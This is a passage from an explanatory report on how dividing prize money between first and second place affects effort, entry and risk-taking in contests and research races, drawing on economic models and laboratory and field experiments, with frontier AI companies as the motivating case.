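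This result seems to contradict Szymanski and Valletti's because the two settings differ. Minor's contestants all draw their abilities from the same pool, and nobody can identify the strong one in advance. Szymanski and Valletti's three-person result depends on two contestants seeing that first place is nearly out of reach and competing with each other instead.

### When the strongest effort always wins

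In a lottery even a weak contestant has some chance of an upset. All-pay auctions with several different prizes and unequal contestants don't allow for that, and they are much harder to solve, partly because the contestants may choose their efforts from different ranges. In *Asymmetric all-pay contests with heterogeneous prizes*, Xiao (2016) ranked contestants by their cost of effort and considered two patterns of prizes, including a geometric one in which each prize is a fixed fraction of the prize above. Every such contest has exactly one equilibrium, and Xiao gave a procedure for finding it. Having only one equilibrium matters because, if there were several, the effect of a larger second prize might depend on which one the contestants played.

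*Equilibrium analysis of the all-pay contest with two nonidentical prizes* (Xiao, 2018) derives explicit formulas for three or more unequal contestants and any two different prizes, and uses them to compute the split that produces the most total effort. *Allocation of prizes in asymmetric all-pay auctions* shows that several prizes can also produce more total effort than one when unequal contestants know one another's valuations and agree on which prizes are better.

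In these models, a stronger contender for first place is also a stronger contender for second. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* (Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. Its example is a company filling two management jobs, one in Tel Aviv and a better-paid one in New York. An American candidate may value the New York job most, while an Israeli candidate values the Tel Aviv job more than any rival does.

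Most of their analysis concerns two strong contestants, who value first place highly, and one weak contestant, who values it less. In one case the weak contestant stays out. Suppose first and second place are worth 10 and 5 to each strong contestant, and 4 and 2 to the weak one. If the weak one stays out, the strong contestants are each sure of at least 5 and compete only for the extra 5 that first place brings. Each picks an effort at random between 0 and 5, with every level equally likely. If the weak contestant joined, each unit of effort would win it prizes worth only 0.8 on average, so it does better staying out.

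The weak contestant can come out ahead if the values of second place change. When the two strong contestants value first and second place at 10 and 0.5, and the weak one values them at 9 and 8, the model gives the weak contestant an expected profit of about 1, while the strong ones only break even. Each strong contestant competes for first place and gains almost nothing from coming second. The weak contestant values second place almost as much as first, so it can aim lower and profit from the competition between the other two. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the value of first place has the greatest influence on who comes out ahead, but that the value of second place can reverse the order.

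A valuable second place can thus keep a trailing contestant both active and profitable, provided it is valuable to that contestant in particular. If second place were worth 8 to all three contestants, the two strong ones could fall back on it too.

### Someone to beat, or something to finish

All these gains require a contestant who might fail to finish second. If the favourite, who is ten times as productive, faces one weak rival in the lottery instead of two, the loser gets the second prize automatically. Under winner-take-all, the favourite then exerts an effort of 83 and the rival 8.3. Adding a second prize of 40 cuts both efforts by two fifths, to 50 and 5, because it narrows the gap between the prizes and there is no third contestant to compete with for second place.

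A third contestant helps only if it is good enough to threaten second place. In the earlier case, where the favourite is certain to win and two others compete for a second prize of 40, the two spend 10 each if they are equals. If one is ten times as productive as the other, each spends only 3.3, because the discouragement effect now applies to the contest for second place.

With only two contestants, requiring them to finish the job can have the same effect as adding a third, as it did for the two equal companies that each had to commit 30. An underdog needs a second prize to stay in the contest even when finishing is cheap. Suppose the weaker of the two must pay only 5 to complete its project. In a winner-take-all contest, its expected profit before that cost is 0.8, so it drops out. If it can earn 40 by completing the project in second place, it stays, and the favourite exerts an effort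 of 50 instead of coasting.

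## Experiments that changed how prizes were divided

Researchers have tested several of these predictions by running the same contest repeatedly with different prizes. Some gave participants real work, such as solving mazes, and counted how much they completed. Others asked each participant to choose a number representing effort, and charged more money for higher numbers. Choosing a number is less lifelike, but researchers can calculate what theory predicts because they know the cost of each choice, whereas only the person doing real work knows how much of a burden it is.

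### Splitting a lottery prize

Sheremeta (2009), in *Essays on Experimental Investigation of Lottery Contests*, tested the two-draw lottery that Clark and Riis proposed with 132 students at Purdue University. In each round, students competed in groups of four for a total of 120 francs, an experimental currency in which each franc was worth two US cents. Each student usually started the round with 60 francs and could spend any part of that on a better chance of winning. Most students played 30 rounds under one prize scheme and 30 under another, and the computer chose new rivals for them every round.

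| Prizes in francs | Predicted spending per student | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 120 for one winner among four | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| 90 and 30 among four | 20.0 | 29.3 |
| 60 and 60 among four | 17.5 | 21.6 |
| 60 for the winner of each of two separate pairs | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Spending under the four schemes followed the order that theory predicts. Moving a quarter of the prize money to second place reduced spending only slightly, and the drop was statistically significant only in the last 15 rounds. Splitting the money equally cut spending by 28 percent, compared with a predicted 22 percent.

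Spending varied widely around the averages. In theory, every student in the separate pairs should have spent exactly 15, but they spent anything from 0 to 60.

### Several winners in a sales contest

*Designing Sales Contests* (Lim, Ahearne and Ham, 2009) found that several prizes produced more effort than one. In the first laboratory experiment, 72 students competed in groups of eight for $15 a round. Each student chose a number between 30 and 100, the computer added a random number to represent luck, and the highest totals won. Choosing 60 cost 72 cents and choosing 100 cost $2.

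Students chose 58 on average when the winner took all $15, and 74 when the top three got $5 each. A third group, with ranked prizes of $8.75, $4.46, $1.61 and $0.18, chose 75.

Lim and colleagues had expected several prizes to do better than one because people dislike risk. They had first asked students to choose between safer and riskier gambles, and estimated from their answers that a typical student valued a prize at roughly the square root of its dollar amount, which makes $5 worth more than half as much as $15. If students had cared only about their average winnings, the same formula would have predicted 40 percent more effort for a single prize of $15 than for three of $5. The case for several winners in this experiment therefore depends on how contestants feel about risk.

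This may also be why Sheremeta's students responded differently. His largest prize was worth only $2.40, so they had less reason to be cautious. The two contests also differed in size and in how luck affected the result, so the prize money may not be the whole explanation.

Lim and colleagues' model also predicted slightly more effort for ranked prizes than for equal ones, because with ranked prizes even someone sure of a prize has a reason to aim higher. They tested this again with 48 students who played under both schemes. The model predicted effort of 82 for ranked prizes and 77 for equal ones, but students averaged 76 under both. So removing the gap between first and second place did not visibly reduce effort, as long as students still had to outrank most of their rivals to win a prize.

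Experiments with three contestants support the same conclusion. *Asymmetric shocks in contests* (Song and Houser, 2023) used two prize schemes. One paid 14,667 tokens for first place and 4,667 for each of the others, while the other paid 11,330 each for first and second place and 1,330 for third. Both schemes paid about 24,000 tokens in total, and theory predicts the same effort under each. Song and Houser report that Dutcher and colleagues had earlier compared contests of these two kinds and found that a smaller prize for last place motivated people better than a larger prize for first, and made their effort less variable.

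To test whether their results held outside the laboratory, Lim and colleagues recruited 60 trained salespeople who raised money for an American university. The salespeople sold sponsorships for a golf tournament over six weeks, in groups of 15, and each group had a prize budget of $300. Those in the winner-take-all groups brought in $897 each on average. Where the top five got $60 each, the average was $1,391, or 55 percent more. That came to about $7,400 more in sales per group for the same prize money.

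In a second fund-raising task with a prize budget of $200 per group, ranked prizes from $70 down to $7 brought in $333 per person. Five equal prizes of $40 brought in $358, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The sales result is encouraging for prize sharing but imprecise. Each scheme had only 30 people, and the plausible range for the gain in the first task was $72 to $1,048 per person. Lim and colleagues could count sales but couldn't observe effort. The salespeople also differed in skill, so some of the gain may have come from weaker sellers who would have given up on a single prize.

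### Knowing where one stands

Whether weaker contestants give up should depend on whether they know they are weaker. In *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, Freeman and Gelber (2010) tested this with 468 people, who solved pencil-and-paper mazes in groups of six over two 15-minute rounds. In the first round, everyone earned 20 cents per maze. Freeman and Gelber then told half the groups how many mazes each member had solved. In the second round, each group shared $30 under one of three schemes.

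| Prizes in the second round | Mazes solved when first-round scores were known | Mazes solved when they were not |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for everyone, whatever they did | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| $30 for the winner | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| $15, $7, $5, $2 and $1 for the top five | 18.6 | 16.4 |

Sharing the prize made no difference when people didn't know how they compared, but it seemed to help when they did, though the evidence is borderline. The difference between one prize and five is statistically significant in one test (p = 0.04) but just misses the usual standards in another that allows for similarities between members of the same group (p = 0.10).

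The gain came from people in the lower half of each group. With five prizes, those who knew their position improved by about four mazes more than similar people paid a flat $5. With a single prize, they improved no more than those on flat pay. People in the upper half improved by nearly the same amount with one prize as with five.

Freeman and Gelber present their results as support for Moldovanu and Sela's theory, but the match is only partial. Contestants in that theory know how abilities are spread but not how able their own rivals are. The groups without scores are closer to that situation, and sharing had no effect in them. The gain for the weaker half fits better with Szymanski and Valletti's argument about a visible favourite.

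The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of second place. The five-prize scheme halved the first prize and rewarded every step above last, so some people may have been working for the $5 third prize or to avoid coming last.

Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, tested the theory of how best to divide prizes in a contest where subjects of differing ability chose numbers. The theory predicts that effort rises smoothly with ability, which was consistent with average behaviour but not with individual behaviour. Low-ability subjects dropped out, putting in little or no effort, while high-ability subjects tried too hard. These errors offset each other in the average, so a sponsor who looked only at total effort could miss that some contestants had stopped competing.

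People are less ready to give up when they are evenly matched and a rival is only trying hard. In one of Song and Houser's contests, first place paid 11,850 tokens and the other two places paid 6,075 each. Everyone faced the same costs and new rivals each round, so no one was permanently behind. If a subject's rivals put in more than the equilibrium effort, the most profitable response was to do as little as possible and accept the lower payment. Subjects competed even when they believed their rivals were aggressive. People can therefore keep competing when a consolation payment makes quitting the most profitable choice.

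### Who enters

In the experiments with mazes and chosen numbers, people had no work to do outside the contest. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) gave students a choice between a contest and a piece rate. They added up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes, either for 40 cents per correct answer or in competition with three others for $20. In one version of the contest, the winner took all $20. In the other, the contestants split it in proportion to their correct answers.

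Of the 93 students, 24 first competed without a choice, to provide scores for later students to beat. The other 69 made six choices each, three for each kind of contest, after seeing how their rivals had scored when paid a piece rate.

| Rivals | Students who entered when the winner took all | Students who entered when the prize was shared |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| A stronger group | 25% | 43% |
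| A group with a "superstar" | 7% | 51% |
| All groups | 41% | 62% |

The superstar was one of the best performers from the earlier sessions. Almost nobody would compete against a superstar when the winner took the whole prize. When the prize was shared, more students entered against a superstar than against a group whose members were all strong.

The arithmetic of sharing explains why. The superstar groups averaged only 11.5 correct answers per person, because the superstar's companions were weak. Against them, a student who expected to solve 10 problems would get about 22 percent of the prize, or $4.49, compared with $4 at the piece rate. The stronger groups had no superstar but averaged 14.1, which would leave the same student with $3.82. Several good rivals can therefore reduce a competitor's share more than one outstanding rival with weak companions.

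Proportional sharing works like an earned second prize whose size depends on performance, because a student who entered and solved nothing would get nothing.

Sharing the prize increased the number of problems solved inside the contests by 40 percent, from 1,077 to 1,509. But students who stayed out were still solving problems at the piece rate. When Cason and colleagues included their answers, the totals were nearly the same, at 2,517 for winner-take-all and 2,580 for sharing. So the shared prize mostly drew existing effort into the contest. This would suit a sponsor who wants more people working on a particular problem, but would do little for an employer who wants more work overall.

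Students also entered too often. Cason and colleagues estimate that 36 percent of those who entered would have earned more at the piece rate, while only 8.5 percent of those who stayed out would have earned more by entering. Economists usually attribute such mistakes to overconfidence. The mistakes were more common with the shared prize, perhaps because the payoffs from entering and staying out were often close.

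Sharing may attract entrants for another reason when a judge's taste decides the result. Bol, LaViers and Sandvik predict in *The Creativity Contest* (2021) that several smaller prizes will increase participation in contests for creative ideas. People can't tell what an evaluator will like or how much their work would improve their chances, so a single prize may not seem worth trying for. Several prizes reduce some of that uncertainty. This reasoning doesn't depend on any competitor being weak, and could apply to early research where nobody knows which approach will succeed.

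### The strongest contestants and the best result

In theory, sharing a prize leads weaker competitors to try harder and stronger ones to ease off. The experiments provide good evidence that weaker competitors try harder, but much less evidence that stronger ones ease off.

In Freeman and Gelber's groups that knew their scores, the upper half improved by 2.7 mazes more than people on flat pay when there was one prize, and by 2.5 more when there were five. With five prizes, first place paid $15 instead of $30, and second place paid $7 instead of nothing. Cason and colleagues found no drop in individual performance either. In the sessions where students had to compete, they solved an average of 13.4 problems under winner-take-all and 13.6 under sharing. Strong students were about equally likely to enter either contest.

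Freeman and Gelber report that even the top score in each group was highest with five prizes, though the advantage over a single prize was smaller than for total output. This goes against the models in which a sponsor who wants the best single performance should pay only the winner.

People who received $5 regardless still solved 15.6 mazes when they knew their first-round scores, 84 percent of what the five-prize groups solved. Because people did so much of the work for no reward, a change in prizes had little left to affect, so the results don't show that strong contestants never relax. Flat-pay groups also solved nearly three more mazes when they knew the scores than when they didn't, although solving more earned them nothing. Some people evidently wanted to do well against the others for its own sake.

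Contestants did reduce their effort when it had a known money cost. In Sheremeta's experiment, students spent much less when competing for two equal prizes than for a single prize. The students were evenly matched, however, so the experiment doesn't show how a clear favourite would react.

The best maze score is also a poor proxy for the best invention. Someone who solves mazes steadily for 15 minutes will score close to their ability, but a research team might succeed only by trying something that usually fails.

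Freeman and Gelber's subjects reported their own scores, and some responded to the prizes by counting mazes they hadn't properly solved. Among people in the upper half who knew their position, false reports were about 3.6 times as common with five prizes as with flat pay, and 5.8 times as common with one prize, after allowing for first-round misreporting. In the lower half, a single prize led to no significant increase. People cheated where they had a realistic chance of gaining from it, so a prize that keeps more contestants in the running may also give more of them a reason to cut corners.

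### Why students overspend in lotteries

Students spent 23 to 47 percent more than equilibrium predicts in every version of Sheremeta's lottery. When one winner took all 120 francs, four students together spent as much as the prize was worth, so on average they gained nothing by competing.

Overspending is common in lottery experiments but not in every kind of contest. In Lim and colleagues' laboratory contests, effort was close to or slightly below the predicted level. Song and Houser similarly report that past experiments on contests where luck is added to effort found little or no overspending on average, though individuals varied widely.

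Simple error explains part of the overspending. In what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, people make mistakes, but make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. These mistakes tend to pull average spending towards the middle of the permitted range. For students with 60 francs, the middle is 30, which is above every prediction in Sheremeta's table. Sheremeta (2009), in *Contest Design*, reports that overspending disappeared when students started with only 40 francs, although he tested this in just one session of 12 students. He also found that students who were less averse to risk overspent more.

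A pull toward the middle of the range also fits two of Lim and colleagues' three prize schemes. The middle was 65, and students chose slightly less than the predicted 78 and 82. It doesn't fit the winner-take-all scheme, where theory predicted 63 and students chose 58, which is further from the middle.

People may also enjoy winning, which would make first place worth more to them than the prize alone. Other contests in Sheremeta's dissertation provide evidence that they do. By the lottery formula, enjoyment worth 40 francs would explain the overspending when four students competed for 120 francs, but the figure is only 19 francs for the separate pairs, who competed for 60. Enjoyment would have to grow with the prize or the number of rivals beaten to explain both results, and it probably isn't the only cause.

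For a race between companies, the effect of starting money is the most interesting of these explanations. If it holds beyond one small session, a contestant's spending depends on how much money it has as well as on what it can win. A trailing company that has just raised a large sum might then keep competing even when the prizes alone no longer justify it. Its board and investors may correct this mistake, but they may also be overconfident.

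### From a few minutes to several years

The salespeople's contest lasted six weeks and had a top prize of $300. All the other contests whose prizes and rounds are described above lasted minutes and had prizes of a few dollars. A company that spends billions over several years differs from these contestants in ways that could make prize sharing more or less effective.

Students who give up on a maze have to sit in the same room until the round ends, so they lose little by carrying on. A company that gives up can save most of its future spending and move its staff to other work. Its position is closer to that of the students in Cason and colleagues' experiment, who had paid work elsewhere. How the prize was divided greatly affected whether those students entered, but it had almost no effect on how hard they worked after entering. If companies behave similarly, a larger reward for second place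 would mainly affect whether a trailing company continues.

The attitudes to risk in these experiments may not carry over to frontier AI. Lim and colleagues' students worked harder for three prizes because a sure $5 appealed to them more than a one-in-three chance of $15. Shareholders who own many companies can focus mostly on the average return, which would favour a single prize. A founder whose company would fail without a second prize may be more cautious than the students were.

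The number of prizes may also matter more than their size. *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019), a field experiment on working hours, found that offering a contest prize raised work time and effort by over 80 percent compared with offering no financial incentive. A low prize did about as well. This suggests that a small prize can produce most of the effect in a small contest. It's doubtful that the same holds for a company, which needs money to build a large data centre, however much it enjoys competing.

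The laboratory contests also reset after each round, so a student who did badly could try again a minute later, against different people, without starting behind. A trailing competitor in a real race has to make up lost ground and may get only one attempt.

Sheremeta, Lim and colleagues, Freeman and Gelber, and Cason and colleagues all divided a fixed prize budget, whereas a growing market can increase the reward for second place without reducing the reward for first. Under the lottery formula, each student should spend 22.5 when Sheremeta's single prize of 120 is offered. Adding a second prize of 30 should raise that to about 25.6, while taking the 30 out of the first prize, as Sheremeta did, should lower it to 20.

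## Races that unfold in steps

In most of the contests described so far, each contestant chooses its effort once. In a long research race, rivals can see each other's progress and adjust their effort. A trailing competitor that works hard may only catch up, and catching up is worth something only if the competition that follows leaves it with a profit. A modest lead can therefore decide a race long before anyone finishes.

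### How a small lead can end a race

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, begins with two runners who find running more painful the faster they go. A runner who starts well behind may decide that effort is futile and give up, which lets the leader finish at a comfortable pace. Vickers treats this as a conjecture to prove, because the trailing runner gives up only if they believe the leader would speed up when chased.

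Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, worked out when that belief is correct. In their simplest model, two firms research at a fixed pace, and experience raises a firm's chance of making the discovery. Research therefore loses money early on and makes money later. A firm without a rival could profit, but if two firms both kept going until the discovery, each would expect a loss.

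Suppose firm A starts slightly before firm B. A will be the first to have enough experience to profit even against an active rival. From then on A will never quit, so B will have to. B foresees this and quits at the start, because any money it spent on research until then would be wasted. Any head start is enough, even though discovery is partly luck and B might have won had it stayed in.

Another model divides the race into steps. In each period a firm can stand still, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees its rival's moves one period late. A firm two or more steps behind quits because the leader can always stay ahead, and the leader then advances one step at a time to the finish. A firm one step behind can still draw level if it advances two steps while the leader advances one.

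For example, suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5 and a sprint costs 20. The leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. If the leader walks and the laggard sprints, they tie, and each gets the patent half the time. Neither side can afford to be predictable:

- A sprint costs the laggard 20 and brings it 50 on average if the leader walks. It breaks even when the leader walks 40 percent of the time.
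- Walking saves the leader 15 but costs it 50 on average if the laggard sprints. The leader is indifferent when the laggard sprints 30 percent of the time and quits otherwise.

With a consolation payment of 40, a tie is worth only 30 more than losing. By the same reasoning as before, the leader now walks two thirds of the time and the laggard sprints half the time. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 6 to 17 percent. The leader has less reason to hurry, which makes it more worthwhile for the laggard to chase. The payment also shortens the stretch of an even race in which both firms are certain to sprint, from the last four steps to the last two.

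In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) let rivals take turns and choose how far to move each time. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that any effect of competition on the winner is limited to the first stage. In Vickers's account of this work, whether a firm is "far enough ahead" depends on distance, how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A firm that is further from the finish can still drive out its rival if it is known to value the prize much more.

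### A race to two wins

A hypothetical race between two contestants shows how paying the loser and paying for each step won affect the trailing contestant differently. The first to win two steps gets a final prize of 1, and the other gets a consolation payment L. The winner of each step also gets a stage prize d. Each step is an all-pay auction, and one contestant has already won the first step.

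If the laggard wins the next step, the score is level. Both sides then value winning the last step equally, and equal rivals in an all-pay auction compete away everything above what the loser gets. A level score is therefore worth only L to the laggard, which it would have received anyway, so it gains only d by winning the step. The leader gets 1 + d if it wins the step and can expect only L if it doesn't, so its stake is 1 + d − L.

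The formulas for unequal rivals in an all-pay auction then give the spending on this step.

| Stage prize d | Consolation payment L | Leader spends | Laggard spends | Laggard wins the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any amount below 1 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 14% |

Without a stage prize, whoever loses the first step gives up, however large the consolation payment L, and the leader wins the second step without effort. Contestants compete only in the first step, where each one's effort averages (1 − L)/2. Raising L from 0 to 0.5 halves that average, from 0.5 to 0.25.

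With a stage prize, the consolation payment makes the laggard sit out less often, 71 percent of the time instead of 83 percent. The leader has less to lose from being caught, so a smaller threat is enough to keep it spending. The laggard's chance of winning the race rises from 4 to 7 percent, which is still low because it has to win another step after drawing level.

These results depend on the rule that the higher effort always wins. If each step is a lottery contest instead, level rivals keep part of the value they compete for, so drawing level is worth something in itself. Even with no stage prize, the laggard's effort is about 0.047 × (1 − L), where L is the consolation payment. The leader's effort is three times as high, and the laggard wins the step a quarter of the time. A consolation payment of 0.5 halves both efforts. With a stage prize of 0.2, the same payment lowers the laggard's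 effort from 0.115 to 0.091, whereas it raised the laggard's effort in the all-pay auction.

A lead still discourages the laggard when each step of the race is a lottery. Cai, writing on contests between groups, notes that Klumpp and Polborn found this effect to be significant. The laggard spends much less than the leader but doesn't stop altogether.

### Prizes for single steps

*Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) solves the all-pay race for any number of steps. The contestants may need different numbers of wins and value the final prize differently. Without stage prizes, there is no contest at most scores, because one side has given up. With a stage prize of any size, both sides compete at every step, and the race can reach any score.

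Their spending follows an unexpected pattern. The figures below apply the paper's formulas to equal rivals with a final prize of 1 and a stage prize of 0.2.

| Score | Combined spending on the next step | Laggard's chance of winning it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.2 | No laggard |
| One step apart | 0.12 | 8% |
| Two or more steps apart | 0.2 | 50% |

A contestant two steps behind is much more likely to win the next step than a contestant one step behind. Even if it wins, it will still be one step behind and expect nothing from the final prize, while the leader will still expect all of it. Only the stage prize is at stake, and both want it equally, so they fight equally hard. When the gap is one step, the leader also has the final prize to defend. A contestant far behind can therefore win several steps and get back into the race, although the last step to a level score is the hardest.

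Konrad and Kovenock suggest that in research the stage prize may be knowledge that spills over from one step, or a lower cost of making something else. In sport it may be the cup and sponsorship that come with winning a single Grand Prix. A government could also create a stage prize by granting patents on intermediate research results, a policy Grossman and Shapiro (1987) considered in *Dynamic R&D Competition*.

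A contestant's position again depends on how much it values winning. Without stage prizes, a contestant that needs only three more wins will still give up against a rival that needs four but values the final prize twice as much.

Close races can also become very expensive. In Konrad and Kovenock's model, contestants on average spend no more than the final prize is worth when there are no stage prizes. But money already spent doesn't affect whether the next step is worth winning, so a long run of alternating wins can lead one contestant to spend several times the prize's value. Konrad and Kovenock offer this as one explanation of why wars can destroy more than the victor gains.

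Stage prizes cost the organiser money. In the race to two wins with no consolation payment, a stage prize of 0.2 raises the contestants' total expected spending from 1 to about 1.42, and the extra 0.42 equals what the organiser expects to pay in stage prizes. An organiser with a fixed prize budget has to take that money from the final prize. Feng and Lu (2018) studied this problem, in which the organiser divides a fixed prize according to how many steps each contestant wins.

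Suppose a contest has a prize budget of 1 and at most three steps. The organiser can give the whole budget to the first contestant to win two steps, or a third to the winner of each step. If each step is an all-pay auction, total expected effort is 1 either way, but contestants put it all into the first step under winner-take-all and spread it evenly over all three when each step pays. If the steps are lotteries, paying by the step lowers total effort from 0.64 to 0.50. An organiser who wants steady work throughout may accept that loss, but winner-take-all is better if only total effort matters.

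Stage prizes can also bring effort forward. In the two-stage lottery that Iluz and Sela analysed, effort in the first stage counts towards both the stage prize and the final prize, but is harder than effort in the second. If it is only slightly harder, both contestants put in all their effort in the first stage and compete for the two prizes as if they were one. If it is much harder, they save some effort for the second stage and compete for each prize separately.

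Iluz and Sela found that making early effort more costly can leave both contestants better off. Suppose the final prize is worth 100, and the stage prize is worth 40 to one contestant and 20 to the other. When early effort costs no more than 1.2 times as much as later effort, the contestants expect profits of 40.6 and 25.6. When it costs more than about 1.36 times as much, they expect 42.8 and 27.2. The contestant who values the stage prize less can then leave it to the other and still have an even chance at the final prize.

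### When luck decides who advances

Fudenberg and colleagues also studied a race in which firms must make a preliminary invention before a patentable design. A firm with less experience may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, which puts it ahead. The possibility of such overtaking, which they call leapfrogging, can keep a laggard in a race it would otherwise leave. To stay, the laggard must have some chance of becoming the favourite. A chance of winning is not enough, since the laggard had one in their simplest model and still dropped out.

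Vickers let firms choose how hard to work in a race with several such steps. A firm working at pace h has roughly a 0.01 × h chance of completing its current step in the next 0.01 units of time, and pays h²/2 per unit of time. The first firm to complete all its steps gets a prize of 1. The table gives a firm's pace.

| | Rival needs 1 step | Rival needs 2 | Rival needs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm needs 1 step | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
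| Firm needs 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| Firm needs 3 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

Neither firm quits in this model, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. But the leader puts in less effort the further its rival falls behind. A firm one step from the prize exerts effort of 0.667 when its rival is level, 0.378 when the rival is one step behind, and 0.170 when the rival is two steps behind. A leader with one step left wins about 80 percent of the time against a rival with two steps left.

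Because the firms in this model don't mind waiting, a consolation payment of 0.5 halves every pace in the table. Each step takes twice as long on average, but every firm's chance of winning stays the same.

In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in a two-step race.

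People in laboratory experiments follow the theory only in part. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, report that average effort was highest when players were tied. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, which is based on the 1987 model, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and that the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. This agrees with Song and Houser's finding that people often keep competing when they would do better to stop, and it is a reason to doubt that real laggards quit as promptly as the models predict.

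#### Paying the loser for finishing

Vickers's race ends when the first firm finishes. To see the effect of an earned second prize, suppose instead that the loser can continue and is paid when it also completes the project. The rest of this part uses another invented race with the same cost of effort, but the firms now prefer money sooner, discounting the future at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time.

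Start with two level firms, each one step from a first prize of 1. If a firm works at pace h, its rival works at pace y, and losing leaves a firm in a position worth L, then being in the race is worth

U = (h + y·L − h²/2)/(0.1 + h + y).

The firm does best by choosing h = 1 − U, its gain from finishing now. With no second prize (L = 0), both firms work at a pace of 0.70, and the expected wait for the first success is 0.72.

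If there is also a second prize of 0.5, which the loser gets when it completes its own project, the loser continues at a pace of 0.23 instead of stopping. Its position is worth 0.27, less than the full prize, because it still has to do the work and wait for the money. Because losing is now less bad, both firms slow to 0.54 while they compete for first place, and the expected wait for the first success rises to 0.92.

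Paying the loser 0.27 immediately would slow the two firms as much as a prize of the same value that the loser still had to earn, because while the firms are level, all that matters is what losing is worth. The two rewards differ only after the first success, when the loser keeps working if it has a prize left to earn and stops if it has already been paid.

If one firm is behind, the difference appears much earlier. Suppose the leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two.

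| What the loser gets | Leader's pace | Laggard's pace | Expected wait for the first completed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 when it completes the project | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.77 |
| 0.27 as soon as it loses | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.93 |
| Nothing, and the laggard has quit | 0.36 | 0 | 2.79 |

The earned prize makes the laggard work faster than it would under winner-take-all, though it slows down firms that are level. The laggard must complete its next step to win either prize, so each step forward is worth more to it. The consolation payment makes the laggard work more slowly, because it receives the payment for losing however little it has done. The leader slows down in both cases because it loses less by coming second.

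The last row shows how much a leader slows down once it has no rival. It still wants the prize soon, but no longer fears that someone else will take it. Its pace is 0.36, about half the 0.70 it would keep against a level rival, and the wait for a completed project is 70 percent longer than when the laggard keeps competing for only a first prize.

So far the laggard has had no reason to quit. Suppose it must pay 0.1 to stay in the race and cannot come back if it leaves. Before the 0.1 is deducted, continuing gains it only about 0.05 under winner-take-all or with a consolation payment, so it quits, like the companies that each had to commit 30. With the earned prize, continuing gains it 0.17 before the deduction, so it stays.

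If a second prize keeps a laggard from leaving the race, the leader works at a pace of 0.43 instead of 0.36, and the first success comes after 1.77 units of time instead of 2.79. If the laggard was going to stay anyway, the same prize delays the first success slightly, from 1.64 to 1.77. Predicting how a second prize affects the leader's pace therefore requires knowing whether the laggard was close to leaving.

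### When nobody knows whether the goal is possible

In all these races, someone will eventually finish if the contestants keep working. But researchers often don't know whether an idea can work at all, and each failure makes them less hopeful. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) studied how an organiser should divide a prize in that situation and when it should announce that someone has succeeded.

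An invented example with two contestants and two rounds illustrates their argument. The idea has a 20 percent chance of being workable. If it is, each attempt succeeds half the time; otherwise, every attempt fails. Each attempt costs 3, and the prize is 100.

Suppose the first contestant to succeed wins the whole prize and the organiser announces the success at once. Both contestants try in the first round. If they hear no announcement, each knows that both attempts failed, and the chance that the idea is workable drops to about 6 percent. Another attempt would then earn only 2.9 on average even if the rival stopped, so both give up.

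Suppose the organiser says nothing until the end and divides the prize equally among all who succeeded. A contestant that fails in the first round knows only about its own failure, so it still puts the chance that the idea is workable at 11 percent. If the idea is workable, the rival has a 75 percent chance of succeeding over the two rounds, so a success would bring 62.5 on average. A second attempt is therefore worth about 3.5, and both contestants try again. The chance that someone finds a workable idea rises from 75 to 94 percent.

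Neither hiding successes nor sharing the prize works alone. If the organiser hides successes but still gives everything to the first to succeed, a contestant's rival may already have won, so a second attempt is worth at most 2.8. If the organiser shares the prize but announces successes, both contestants can again infer from silence that both have failed. Halac, Kartik and Liu proved more generally that a winner-take-all contest with immediate announcements does at least as well as one with only one of these changes, but that making both changes can do better.

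Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, reach a different answer for a search that happens only once. In their model, each person decides whether to pay the cost of searching, and a single prize gives the best chance that somebody finds the object. Because there is only one search, nobody needs a reason to try again after failing and losing hope. A single prize may still not be best for the organiser once the payout is taken into account.

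Companies that launch products can't usually hide their successes, so a market is closer to the version with sharing and announcements. In that version, contestants quit if the first round passes without an announcement, but a laggard whose rival succeeds has a strong reason to continue, because it now knows that the idea works. In the example, another attempt costs 3 and gives the laggard an even chance of a 50 share, for an expected value of 25, so it tries again immediately, whereas under winner-take-all it would stop.

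## How second-place rewards change laggards' risk-taking

The laggards in the last section could only decide how hard to work and whether to quit. Many real laggards can also swap a dependable plan for one that will probably fail but might put them in front. A laggard rewarded only for winning has good reason to do this, because it gets nothing for a close second place and so loses nothing by falling further behind.

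Suppose a company is trailing near the end of a race for a first prize of 100. If it keeps improving its current design, it has a 5 percent chance of finishing first and will otherwise finish second. If it switches to an untested design, it has a 15 percent chance of finishing first and will otherwise have nothing that works. Under winner-take-all, improving the current design is worth 5 on average and switching is worth 15, so the company switches.

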